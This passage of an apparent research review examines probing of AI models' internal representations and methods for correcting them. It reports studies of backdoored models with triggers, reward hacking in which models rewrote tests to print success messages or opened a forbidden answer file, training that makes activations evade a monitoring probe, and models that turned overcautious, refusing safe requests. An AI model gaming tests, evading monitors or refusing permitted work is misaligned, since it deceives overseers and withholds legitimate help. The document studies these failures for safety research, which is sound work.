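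*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts grammatical categories with 85 percent accuracy. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe could be predicting the category from the word's identity.

A probe for grammar may succeed only because it detects word identity, which correlates with grammar. One way to test for this is to predict the activations from a set of known properties, then leave out one property at a time and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If leaving out grammar makes no difference once word identity is included, the activations contain nothing about grammar beyond what the words imply. In experiments on models of text and speech, grammar and word identity each made a separate contribution, so word identity wasn't the whole explanation. The method still doesn't show whether a model uses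 either property.

A correlate can also account for very high scores. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a model trained to behave dangerously whenever its input contained a trigger. To find a direction for detecting this behaviour, they compared the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The direction separated triggered inputs from others with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this success to the large difference between activations with and without the trigger, which many directions would detect. The direction is still useful for detecting triggered inputs, but its high score doesn't show that the model recognized its own behaviour as dangerous.

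Researchers who suspect that a probe relies on a particular correlate can control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on them. This preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the activations and their labels. In the main results, all 50 real probes outperformed their controls, with an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

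### What a human would say

The labels used to train a probe usually come from people, and people make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, and mistakes 50 faulty ones for correct. A probe that tracked whether the programs work would agree with 950 of the labels, while a probe that tracked what the reviewer would conclude could agree with all 1,000. Training favours the second probe, and so would testing on more programs labelled by the same reviewer.

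*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano et al., 2021) describes this problem and uses the term "human simulator" for a system that reports what a person would believe. A language model could easily learn to represent what people would say, because it learned by predicting text that people wrote. The problem is worst when a probe is meant to show whether the model knows it has succeeded. A faulty program that passes weak tests may look finished to a reviewer, and this is when designers most want to know whether the model has recognized the failure.

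To tell whether a probe is detecting the truth or predicting the reviewer's judgment, researchers need cases where the reviewer is wrong and they can establish the truth another way, such as with a complete set of tests. If the probe's output matches the test results in those cases, it isn't just predicting the reviewer's judgment. Researchers can't run this check where people have no independent way to find out the truth.

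### A correct answer that the model doesn't give

Some studies rule out more of these explanations. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, prompts that assigned a word to each of two keys. A prompt might state that KEY1 is "apple", continue with several hundred words or word fragments of filler, state that KEY2 is "banana", add more filler and then ask for KEY1. The filler repeated the wrong word, which made mistakes likely. In another version, the prompt assigned several words to the same key, and the model had to give the first.

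Researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations at the point where it answers. They tested the probes on new prompts for which the model had chosen a wrong word from about 50 candidates. Random guessing would be right about 2 percent of the time.

| Task and length of each stretch of filler | Model's accuracy on all prompts | Probe on errors, layer 0 | Probe on errors, layer 18 | Probe on errors, layer 35 |
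|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 | 20.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys, 512 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, 256 | 6.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

In the first row, the probe found the correct word in 73.9 percent of the cases that the model got wrong. This is good evidence that the model had the answer and didn't give it. The test covers only the model's errors, so the model's accuracy is zero by selection, and cases it answered correctly can't raise the probe's score. The test also uses the same measure for the probe and the model. The correct word changes from prompt to prompt, so general features of a prompt give the probe little help in finding it.

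Karim and colleagues don't report a control task, but the probe on layer 0 serves much the same purpose. It had the same labels and amount of data as the later probe, but did no better than guessing. The later probe's success therefore depends on the network having moved information about the word to the position where it produces its answer.

The evidence is limited because the task is artificial, the table covers one model, and the other conditions gave much weaker results. Information about the correct word may also have raised that word's score without lifting it above the wrong word's, as in the toy network whose answer never changed. In that sense, the model could have been using the information, but too weakly to change its answer.

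In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what a probe could predict from a model's activations with what could be predicted from the prompt. They had three language models play simple games repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy. A linear probe estimated hidden facts about the game from the activations just before each move. They also trained a predictor of the same kind directly on the moves and payoffs stated in the prompt. This predictor stayed near chance for the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type, both of which take some calculation, so the probe's success on these was evidence that the model had done part of that calculation.

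For the opponent's strategy, however, the direct predictor did almost as well as the probe, because the strategy is close to a count of past moves. Sobotka and colleagues found that choosing the best response to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. This shows that the models failed to exploit information they had, but, given how well the direct predictor did, it is weaker evidence that they had worked out anything beyond a summary of the prompt. When the researchers steered activations along the probe's direction, play moved towards the intended strategy in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the models did make some use of this representation.

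### When a probe misses something

The table also shows that a probe can fail at one layer and succeed at another. Someone who had tested only layer 18 would have found the correct word in 8.3 percent of the errors and might have concluded that the model had lost it.

A network can even use information that a probe barely detects. In the middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting network, probes on the patches containing shapes predicted the total count with only limited accuracy. But when Huang and Chang copied one shape's activations from an image with two shapes over the same shape in an image with one, the network answered 2 instead of 1. With three or four shapes, copying moved the answer toward the full count but often not all the way, which suggests that these activations contain rough information about the total.

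Too little data may have lowered some of these scores. Huang and Chang describe a training set of 750 images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each list of activations. Karim and colleagues trained each probe on about 400 prompts, or eight for each candidate word. With so few examples, a probe can decode a cleaner representation but miss a messier one. Too few passes through the data have the same effect. Sobotka and colleagues found that a probe recovered the opponent's first and latest moves almost perfectly after about 20 passes, but needed more for moves from the middle of the game, even though all of these moves were in the prompt.

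A linear probe can also miss a property that depends on a combination of activations. Suppose that one activation $a$ is $+1$ if the CoinRun character faces right and $-1$ if it faces left, while another activation $b$ is $+1$ if the coin is to the right and $-1$ if it is to the left. The character faces the coin exactly when $ab=1$. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear score

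$$w_1a+w_2b+c$$

has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for this property, whatever the weights. A probe that can multiply the two activations is always right. But it may be doing the multiplication itself, in which case the network never represented that the character faces the coin. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend caution when only complex probes succeed. They cite a result from 2025 in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialized network to a chosen explanation of how it works.

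Sometimes a model's answers show that a probe has missed something. One of the games Sobotka and colleagues used, The Chameleon, has a secret word that one player must infer from clues. They compared the model's activations with its stored vectors for the candidate words, rather than training a probe on labels. This method did worse than asking the model for the word. The model may have worked some of it out only when asked, but its better answers at least show that the method underestimated what the model could infer.

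### A triage model with a 53-point gap

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, make one of the strongest claims that a model fails to use what it knows. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 short medical messages and asked it to identify any hazard that needed action, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. It detected 65 of 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1 percent. A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and describe the result as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

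A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real patient messages with identifying details removed.

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases | Hazards the model detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | 132 | 68 | 62 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 | 3 |

Most of the hazards were physician-written and most of the benign cases were real. A detector that recognized only the source, with no medical information, would give a high score to 91.7 percent of hazards and 26.6 percent of benign cases. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

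$$\frac{1+0.917-0.266}{2}\approx 0.83.$$

The same subtraction would give this detector a gap of about 37 points between knowledge and action. If it called every physician-written case a hazard, it would be right on about 80 percent of the 400 cases, compared with 70 percent for the model's own answers and 96 percent for the probe.

The source of the messages can't explain the whole result. The probe wrongly ranked roughly 680 of the 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case (144 × 256). Even if all those errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which both cases were physician-written, the AUROC for those pairs would be about 0.92. The same calculation for the 2,256 pairs of real messages gives a minimum of only 0.70. Basu and colleagues report the model's answers separately for each source, but they don't break down the probe's results that way in their main results or appendix. Shuffling the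 labels within each source and retraining the probe would show how much the source contributed.

The probe may also depend largely on which words a message contains. It used activations averaged over the whole input. At layer 0, where the network has done little or nothing to combine the words, the probe's AUROC was already 0.964. The lowest AUROC across the 28 layers was 0.954, at layer 3. The best layer ranked roughly half as many pairs wrongly as layer 0 did, so later processing may have added some useful information. But a simple classifier trained on the words alone might have come close to these scores, and Basu and colleagues report no such baseline.

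### Two measures that don't subtract

Unlike AUROC, sensitivity depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.982, and its scores for hazards and benign cases follow two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold were so strict that only one benign case in a thousand raised an alarm, the detector would catch 45 percent of the hazards. It would then have the same sensitivity as the model, even though it ranks cases as well as the probe does.

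The model was less strict, raising a false alarm in 15.6 percent of benign cases. At that rate, the imagined detector would catch about 97 percent of hazards. A fairer comparison, with the probe and the model measured at the same false-alarm rate, could therefore still show a large gap.

The scoring method was a bigger problem. A program searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted a reply without any of them as a miss. But the model had been told it was advising a care coordinator, so it often wrote things like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose to 72.9 percent. So in at least 40 of the 79 supposed misses, the model had recommended action. The gap, calculated as in the paper, shrinks from 53 to 25 points.

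The labels came from physicians who agreed on each case, so the probe might predict what physicians would say, as a human simulator would, rather than what is true. The difference is probably small for this task, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Four attempts to correct the errors

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using a model's internal states to correct its misses. They applied one to Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through thousands of named medical concepts, and changed the values of concepts related to the hazard. They used the other three on the Qwen model:

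- They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to the values they had in correctly detected cases.
- They computed the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards at layer 22 and added it while the model ran.
- They did the same at layer 23, where the probe had worked best, with strengths of up to 10.

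The table gives the best reported result for each of the three methods used on Qwen. For Steerling-8B, it gives the result of setting the hazard concepts to zero, which can be compared with the result of setting random concepts to zero. Another configuration of Steerling-8B did slightly better, correcting 19 misses and losing 24 correct detections.

| Method | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost | Random comparison |
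|---|---|---|---|
| Changing concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Setting sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Adding the difference at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Adding the difference at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed at this strength |

The last method did best, but it left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. At strength 1 it did no better than a random direction. At strength 5 it gained a net 10 cases, while a random direction lost a net 6, so its effect probably didn't come only from disturbing the model. Basu and colleagues conclude that a model's internal knowledge is hard to turn into correct answers.

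That conclusion holds only if the model had the knowledge in the cases it missed. If the probe mainly detected sources and suggestive words, there may have been no judgement of hazard to pass on to the answer, and steering could have failed for that reason alone. Basu and colleagues trained no probe on Steerling-8B, so they had no comparable measure of its knowledge.

Steering could also have failed even if the model had the knowledge. The probe used activations averaged over the whole message, but the experimenters changed only the last position. They also steered along a different direction from the one that separates hazards from benign cases. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.50, where 1 would mean the same direction. At least half of the "misses" were really recommendations worded differently, so the difference between detected and missed cases may partly reflect how the model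 phrases its advice.

Even the successes are hard to interpret, because a direction that made the model recommend urgent care for every message would correct all 79 misses and lose none of the 65 correct detections. The results don't show how steering affected the 256 benign cases, so we can't rule this out. A more informative experiment would first show that the probe ranks the 39 remaining misses above benign cases from the same source, and then change the activations that the probe used.

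### Controls for a claim of knowledge

Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, simple probes, tests at several layers, repetition with different random seeds and data splits, and interventions to test whether the model uses what a probe finds. The problems above suggest some additions. Before accepting that a model knows its intended goal but doesn't act on it, I would want a study to do the following:

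- **Compare the probe with simpler sources of the same information.** These include the raw input, the earliest layer and a control task, along with the comparison networks and codelengths discussed earlier.
- **Hold likely correlates fixed.** The study should report results within each source, position or type of level, and test the probe on sources or levels it hasn't seen.
- **Measure the probe where the model fails.** The model and the probe should face the same cases and the same measure, and someone should read a sample of the failures to check that they are real.
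- **Include cases in which people would judge wrongly.** The labels for these must come from something more reliable than the people's judgement.
- **Look widely before reporting that information is absent.** A probe that fails should at least succeed on another property that the network is known to represent, with the same amount of data.
- **Change the representation and record every effect.** The changes should stay within the range that occurs in normal use, and the study should compare them with random changes and report any new errors.

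Researchers could first compare probes on the CoinRun agent's layers with probes on an agent trained without visible coins, as described earlier. If the first agent's probes did clearly better on levels with unfamiliar layouts, researchers could then swap its coin activations between two levels that differ only in the coin's position, and see whether its moves or its predictions of reward change.

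## Using an unused representation to correct the model

A representation of the intended goal helps designers correct a model only if they can make it control the model's behavior. For the bird classifiers, new final weights were enough. For the medical triage model, steering left most of the missed hazards uncorrected, though the model may not have detected them. Researchers have proposed or tested other ways to use a model's representations. Some strengthen the intended goal, while others only suppress the proxy and rely on ordinary training to replace it with something better.

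### Retargeting the search

The simplest idea is to find the intended goal inside the model and make the model pursue it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) calls this "Just Retarget the Search". Designers would identify the model's concept of what they want and the process it uses to search for plans, then rewire that process to use the concept as its goal. They wouldn't have to teach the model the goal or correct its behaviour case by case.

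The proposal assumes that the model has a search process that works for many goals and a concept that matches what the designers want. The designers must also be able to recognize that concept. Wentworth doubts that they could just pick it from a list, and expects that they would have to write their target in the model's internal language. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values".

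Mini and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They changed one activation to fake the position of the cheese, which sent the maze agent towards a square of their choice. But their results don't show that the agent compares routes.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah doubted that a trained system's search would be separable from its goal. The two discussed A\*, a standard search algorithm. To find a route through a maze, A\* repeatedly explores from the square $n$ with the lowest value of

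$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach the square and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the steps remaining. Suppose that an agent has learned good estimates for reaching the top-right corner. If designers change only the goal, so that the search ends at the cheese, the agent will still explore squares near the corner first. In a large maze it may run out of time before it finds the cheese. The designers would have to replace $h$ as well, and Shah thinks that a capable system's estimates would be highly specific to its goal.

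Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own estimates. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as an estimate for any target. Another commenter gave the counterexample of Stockfish, a chess program whose speed depends on judging which positions are likely to win. Those judgements would be of little use if the goal were to end up with as many pawns as possible.

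So far, the experiments on game-playing agents give little support to Wentworth's assumption. The Craftax agent seemed to have separate reflexes for different goals, and nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent searches. Larger systems may differ because a model that handles many unfamiliar tasks has more use for a general search process. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. If the method worked, it would strengthen the intended goal directly, but it requires the model to represent that goal.

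### Training a strong model on weak labels

One tested method relies on training to find the right concept. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues asked whether a strong model could learn a task properly from a weaker model's flawed labels. They hoped the labels would bring out what the strong model already knew without teaching it the weaker model's mistakes. This would matter for future systems whose work people can't reliably judge.

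*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels and use it to label new examples. They fine-tune a large model on those labels, then fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The share of the possible improvement that the weak labels achieve is the performance gap recovered:

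$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is 60 percent accurate, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 90 percent, the PGR is one half.

When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. This rose to nearly 80 percent when they added a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. Results were particularly poor for reward modelling, the task most like learning what people want, in which the model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. No method worked consistently in every setting, and Burns and colleagues presented the methods as proofs of concept.

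Later theory explains when a student can outperform its teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that the gain is roughly equal to the misfit, the amount by which the trained student still disagrees with its teacher. The reason is easiest to see for a linear layer on fixed features, trained on plenty of data to minimize squared error. Training finds the function $s$ that is closest to the teacher $t$ among those the features can express. If the features can also express the true answer $f$, these three functions form a right-angled triangle, and

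$$\lVert s-f\rVert^2=\lVert t-f\rVert^2-\lVert s-t\rVert^2.$$

A teacher with an error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.10 would therefore produce a student with an error of 0.20. The student copies the teacher's errors except for the part that its features can't express.

This is a problem when the teacher relies on a proxy. If the teacher judges birds by their backgrounds, a student that also represents backgrounds can learn to make the same mistakes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses such cases. It assumes that both networks' features can already express the right answer, and that the student's features partly separate the core feature from the spurious one. The student does better because it learns more from each example. The theory doesn't explain where the useful representation came from.

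Weak-to-strong training strengthens the intended goal to the extent that the labels favour it. A student that outperforms its teacher can't have copied the extra accuracy from the labels, so its success is some evidence of what it represented beforehand. But a network can also average out random mistakes in its labels without any prior knowledge of the task. A useful baseline would be a network of the same size, trained on the same labels from random weights.

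### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Designers who can identify the proxy but not the intended goal could keep the model from using the proxy during training. Casademunt and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. They find directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept, and remove the activations' components along those directions throughout fine-tuning. This is meant to make the model learn to do the task some other way.

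They applied it to emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start to praise dictators. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the method made such behaviour about ten times rarer in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The method required a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret its features.

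Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a related experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the unwanted directions, he had the model read the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, differences in the activations reflected who the model took the speaker to be. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect.

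However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that removing a bad generalization leaves the wanted lesson intact. The model already represented reckless speakers before the fine-tuning, so it had knowledge of something the designers wanted to avoid. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time, so the directions could affect its behaviour as well as predict it.

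*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) had less success using concept ablation to remove biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. Ablating five directions during training reduced the biases only modestly, and substantial bias remained in every model.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) gives better evidence about the intended task. It blocked groups of concepts in a model trained on medical text. Blocking concepts related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of concepts related to mortality made them worse. The model was therefore using relevant medical information alongside the artifacts. With the artifacts blocked, the model could learn to rely more on that information during training, although the blocking didn't strengthen it directly.

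### Discounting reward for shortcuts

In reinforcement learning, designers can use an unwanted direction to change the reward. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their programs. A program received 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

At first, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed some of the new checks. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they began replacing the tests with a line that printed a success message. Phi-4-mini, the larger model, never returned to hacking when Wu and Tang gave it easier problems. Suppressing a proxy may therefore work better when the model can earn reward by solving the problems.

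To find a direction for shortcuts, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about other subjects and computed the average difference in activations over 60 pairs. In one pair, an employee who is scored on closing support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problems. During training, they measured each output's score along this direction, relative to the other outputs in its group. If $z$ is this relative score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, an output with a positive $z$ had its reward $r$ changed to

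$$r'=r\,(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)).$$

With $\alpha=2$, the setting they chose, the penalty can make a reward negative. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, but if $z=1$ its reward becomes $3.5\times(1-1.46)\approx-1.6$. An honest program that compiles but fails the tests keeps its 0.5 points if its shortcut score is below average. With $\alpha=1$, the same hack would still earn about 0.9 points, more than the honest failure. This may explain why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0 percent at $\alpha=1$ but 24.9 percent at $\alpha=2$. A correct program with an above-average shortcut score would also lose its reward at $\alpha=2$.

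The table compares this method with removing the direction only while the model writes its outputs, and with training on tests that the model couldn't rewrite. It shows hacking rates on tests the model can rewrite and solution rates on tests it can't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritable tests, no correction | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
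| Direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Reward reduced for shortcuts | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected throughout | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Changing the reward suppresses the proxy, and the remaining reward for correct programs strengthens the intended goal. But protecting the tests worked better on both measures, so designers who know about a weakness should fix it instead. A program could also have detected these hacks by checking whether the model had rewritten the tests. The method would be more valuable for hacks that are hard to recognize from the output, but this experiment doesn't cover such hacks.

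The direction came from sentences unrelated to programming, which suggests that the models already represented a general difference between exploiting a measure and serving its purpose. However, Wu and Tang didn't try the same penalty with a random direction. They also say that they measured the score at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but then every output for the same prompt would have the same score. Either this description is wrong or the comparison within groups needs another explanation.

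### Training against a probe

Penalizing a model for what a probe reads can teach it to behave better, but it can also change the model's activations so that the probe stops working. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied both effects in Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but was given only a range that contained the target. The exact target was in a separate file that the model was instructed not to open.

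Without a penalty, the share of attempts in which the model cheated by opening the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten training updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalizing scores on a random direction made no difference. When Fel and colleagues penalized scores on a direction associated with cheating, the model stopped opening the file within about ten updates and eventually solved 96 to 98 percent of the problems without it. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated worked in only one of three training runs.

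Better arithmetic doesn't fully explain these honest solutions. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so after the penalty removed the shortcut of opening the file, the model may have learned this pattern as another shortcut, one that the rules allowed. But the improvement wasn't limited to exploiting the pattern. On chess puzzles, which were not part of training, the corrected models solved 48 to 71 percent without opening a forbidden file of answers, compared with 26 percent for the original model.

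To see what happened to the probe, let $q(\tau)$ be its score for an output $\tau$, and let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the model produces that output. The average score changes during training according to the product rule:

$$\nabla\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,q(\tau)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\nabla\pi(\tau)+\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,\nabla q(\tau).$$

The first term makes high-scoring outputs less likely. The second changes the activations the probe reads, which lowers an output's score without making the output less likely. Designers can leave out the second term by treating the score as a fixed number when they compute the update.

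When Fel and colleagues included both terms, the original probe's accuracy at detecting forbidden actions fell from 98 to 57 percent, where guessing would give 50. With only the first term, it stayed at 87 to 90 percent. A new linear probe reached 97 to 98 percent in every case, so the information was still there but had moved away from the direction the old probe used. This supports retraining a monitor regularly, if someone can still supply correct labels. The result doesn't show that the model knew it was doing something wrong, because a probe could succeed by detecting which file the model was about to open.

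The information can also become harder to find. Fel and colleagues explain this with a small linear network whose first layer has weights $W$ and whose output layer has weights $w$. They remove an unwanted feature $x_u$ between the two layers with a fixed projection $P$. The first layer's weights for that feature, $W_u$, then change in proportion to

$$-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,x_u],$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of the error with respect to the network's answer. As long as the feature would help to reduce the error, training writes it back into the activations, along a direction $Pw$ that the output layer already uses. This is a reason to expect a single fixed removal to weaken over a long training run.

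Updating the projection frequently can cause a different problem. When Fel and colleagues recalculated it at least every ten steps in a small nonlinear network, a linear probe found almost no trace of the unwanted feature, but the network remained about 80 percent accurate. No network could exceed 65.2 percent without that feature. The network had stored it as a product with another feature, much like the earlier example in which neither activation alone showed whether a character faced the coin. A nonlinear probe could still read it almost perfectly. This was one run of a toy network, but it shows that a network can keep using a concept after every linear probe for it has failed.

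### If designers could find the goal, could they just train on it?

Finding a representation of the intended goal seems to require the same data that would correct the model directly. A probe trained on ordinary CoinRun levels might learn to find the wall instead of the coin, so researchers need levels where the coin is elsewhere. If they have those levels and can reward the agent correctly in them, they can train the agent on them and would have no need to look inside the model. A small share of such levels was already enough for a large improvement.

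One reply is that using a representation may require fewer labels than direct training, or labels that are easier to obtain. Fel and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. They used DINOv2, a network pretrained on images, and calculated the background direction from 128 images of 64 birds, each shown once on land and once on water. They didn't need labels for the kind of bird in these images.

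If $s$ is the network's score for "waterbird" and $v$ is the background direction, one version of their method adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s\cdot v)^2\big]$$

to the training error. In the toy classifier with $\text{score}=w_b b+w_g g$, the derivative along the background activation is just $w_g$, so the penalty is $\lambda w_g^2$. It makes relying on the background costly and leaves the bird as the other way to reduce the error. Across several versions of the penalty, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6 percent to between 93 and 97.7 percent when they trained the whole network. The method also worked on frozen DINOv2 features, which shows that these already contained the information about birds. As with ImageNet pretraining, that information came from other images and not from the misleading dataset.

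This reply holds when the model already represents the intended feature and designers can vary the proxy without changing anything else. It is less convincing as an argument for looking inside the model, because the same 64 pairs, still without labels for the birds, could be used to train a classifier directly to give both pictures of a bird the same answer. A fair test would compare the two methods on the same pairs.

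Worst-group accuracy also depends on the choice of direction. On the frozen features, it was about 90 percent using the average difference between the two backgrounds and about 80 percent using the direction from a probe trained to recognize backgrounds. A probe that detects a concept well may therefore give a poor direction for changing it.

Fel and colleagues also tried to find a shortcut without naming it in advance. They trained a classifier to recognize collapsed lungs in chest X-rays where every patient with the condition had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. A language model examined 120 features of the X-ray network and rated how likely each was to be a spurious cue. Penalizing reliance on the features it rated as suspicious raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3 percent to at least 56.0 percent, the accuracy achieved by training on balanced data.

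This may not avoid the circularity. The language model saw no labels for drains, but it scored 600 X-rays that the researchers had balanced between patients with and without drains, and the researchers knew which of these patients had collapsed lungs. They also chose their settings on another 100 labelled patients, with equal numbers in each group. A designer with those data could have trained on them directly. The test groups had only 25 patients each, so one patient changed a group's accuracy by four points, and small differences between methods mean little.

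A more convincing reply is that examples separating the two goals may be easy to write in one domain but hard to obtain in another. Wu and Tang derived a direction from sentences about support tickets that separate serving a purpose from exploiting a measure, and this direction helped with programming. The method works only if the model uses the same representation in both domains. Fine-tuning the model on the same sentences might have helped with programming just as much.

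Sometimes the problem isn't visible in individual training examples. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of training in which the language model OLMo 3 learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This stage makes the model more sycophantic, so it more often abandons an answer when a user objects. Yet a judge found fewer than 1 percent of the replies sycophantic, and removing suspicious pairs helped only slightly. Penalizing the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved most of the other gains from training. Relabelling a few bad examples couldn't have achieved this, although designers still needed other examples of sycophancy to find the direction.

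A representation might also reduce how much retraining a model needs, as the work on description length suggests. It can do this only if it is already connected to the skills that the goal requires.

Finally, designers can use a representation as a monitor without changing the model. Direct training corrects the situations it covers, but it gives no warning when the model pursues a proxy in a situation nobody anticipated. A monitor could help even after successful training, since the coding model that had stopped hacking under a correct reward started again soon after the faulty reward returned. But a monitor is useful only if it detects failures that aren't obvious from the output and works in situations unlike those used to build it.

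Using the same probe for training and monitoring undermines this advantage. Leaving the probe out of the training objective removes only some of the optimization pressure on it. If developers keep adjusting the training until the probe detects no problems, they may select a model that the probe can't read. A separate monitor that never influences these decisions would be safer, though developers would find it hard to ignore its repeated alarms.

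### Approval instead of intention

A model that represents what its designers want may also represent what they will approve of. The two usually agree, so designers could easily strengthen the wrong one. Using labels from the designers makes this more likely, because a representation of their approval fits even the labels they got wrong.

The mistake matters more in correction than in monitoring. Suppose a model can write 1,000 different programs for a task. Of these, 100 work, and a reviewer would approve each with 90 percent probability. Another 5 are faulty but so convincing that the reviewer would approve each with 99 percent probability. The reviewer would reject the rest. On average, the reviewer would approve 90 working programs and about 5 faulty ones, so about 95 percent of approved programs would work. But a search for the program most likely to be approved would always pick one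 of the 5 faulty ones.

Retargeting a search at approval could therefore turn rare mistakes by the reviewer into the model's usual behaviour. A better search would find those mistakes more reliably. Shah raised a related difficulty in his exchange with Wentworth. If a system could work well with a fixed concept of the user's intentions directing its search, he asked, why wouldn't training have already put a concept of reward there? In his answer about the outermost call of the search, which sets the overall goal, Wentworth explained where designers would intervene but not how they would tell the two concepts apart.

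Weak-to-strong training has the same problem if the strong student can predict its supervisor's mistakes. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions makes it easier for the student to reject bad labels. But the reward also reinforces whatever the student already predicts, so a student that starts out predicting the supervisor's labels could become more confident in them.

A score inside the model can become a proxy too. Fel and colleagues trained two models using a direction for harmfulness as the only source of reward, with an added term that kept the models close to their original behaviour. Harmful answers became very rare, but the models also refused 14 to 20 percent of safe requests when the score came from a frozen copy of the original model. With longer training, the models produced moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still scored well because the direction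 measured harmfulness but not whether an answer was useful.

The check for human simulators, which uses cases that reviewers get wrong, can also help to distinguish what reviewers approve of from what designers intend. But designers would have to repeat the check after making the model pursue the representation they chose, because the model might then produce convincing faults of a kind the original cases didn't include.
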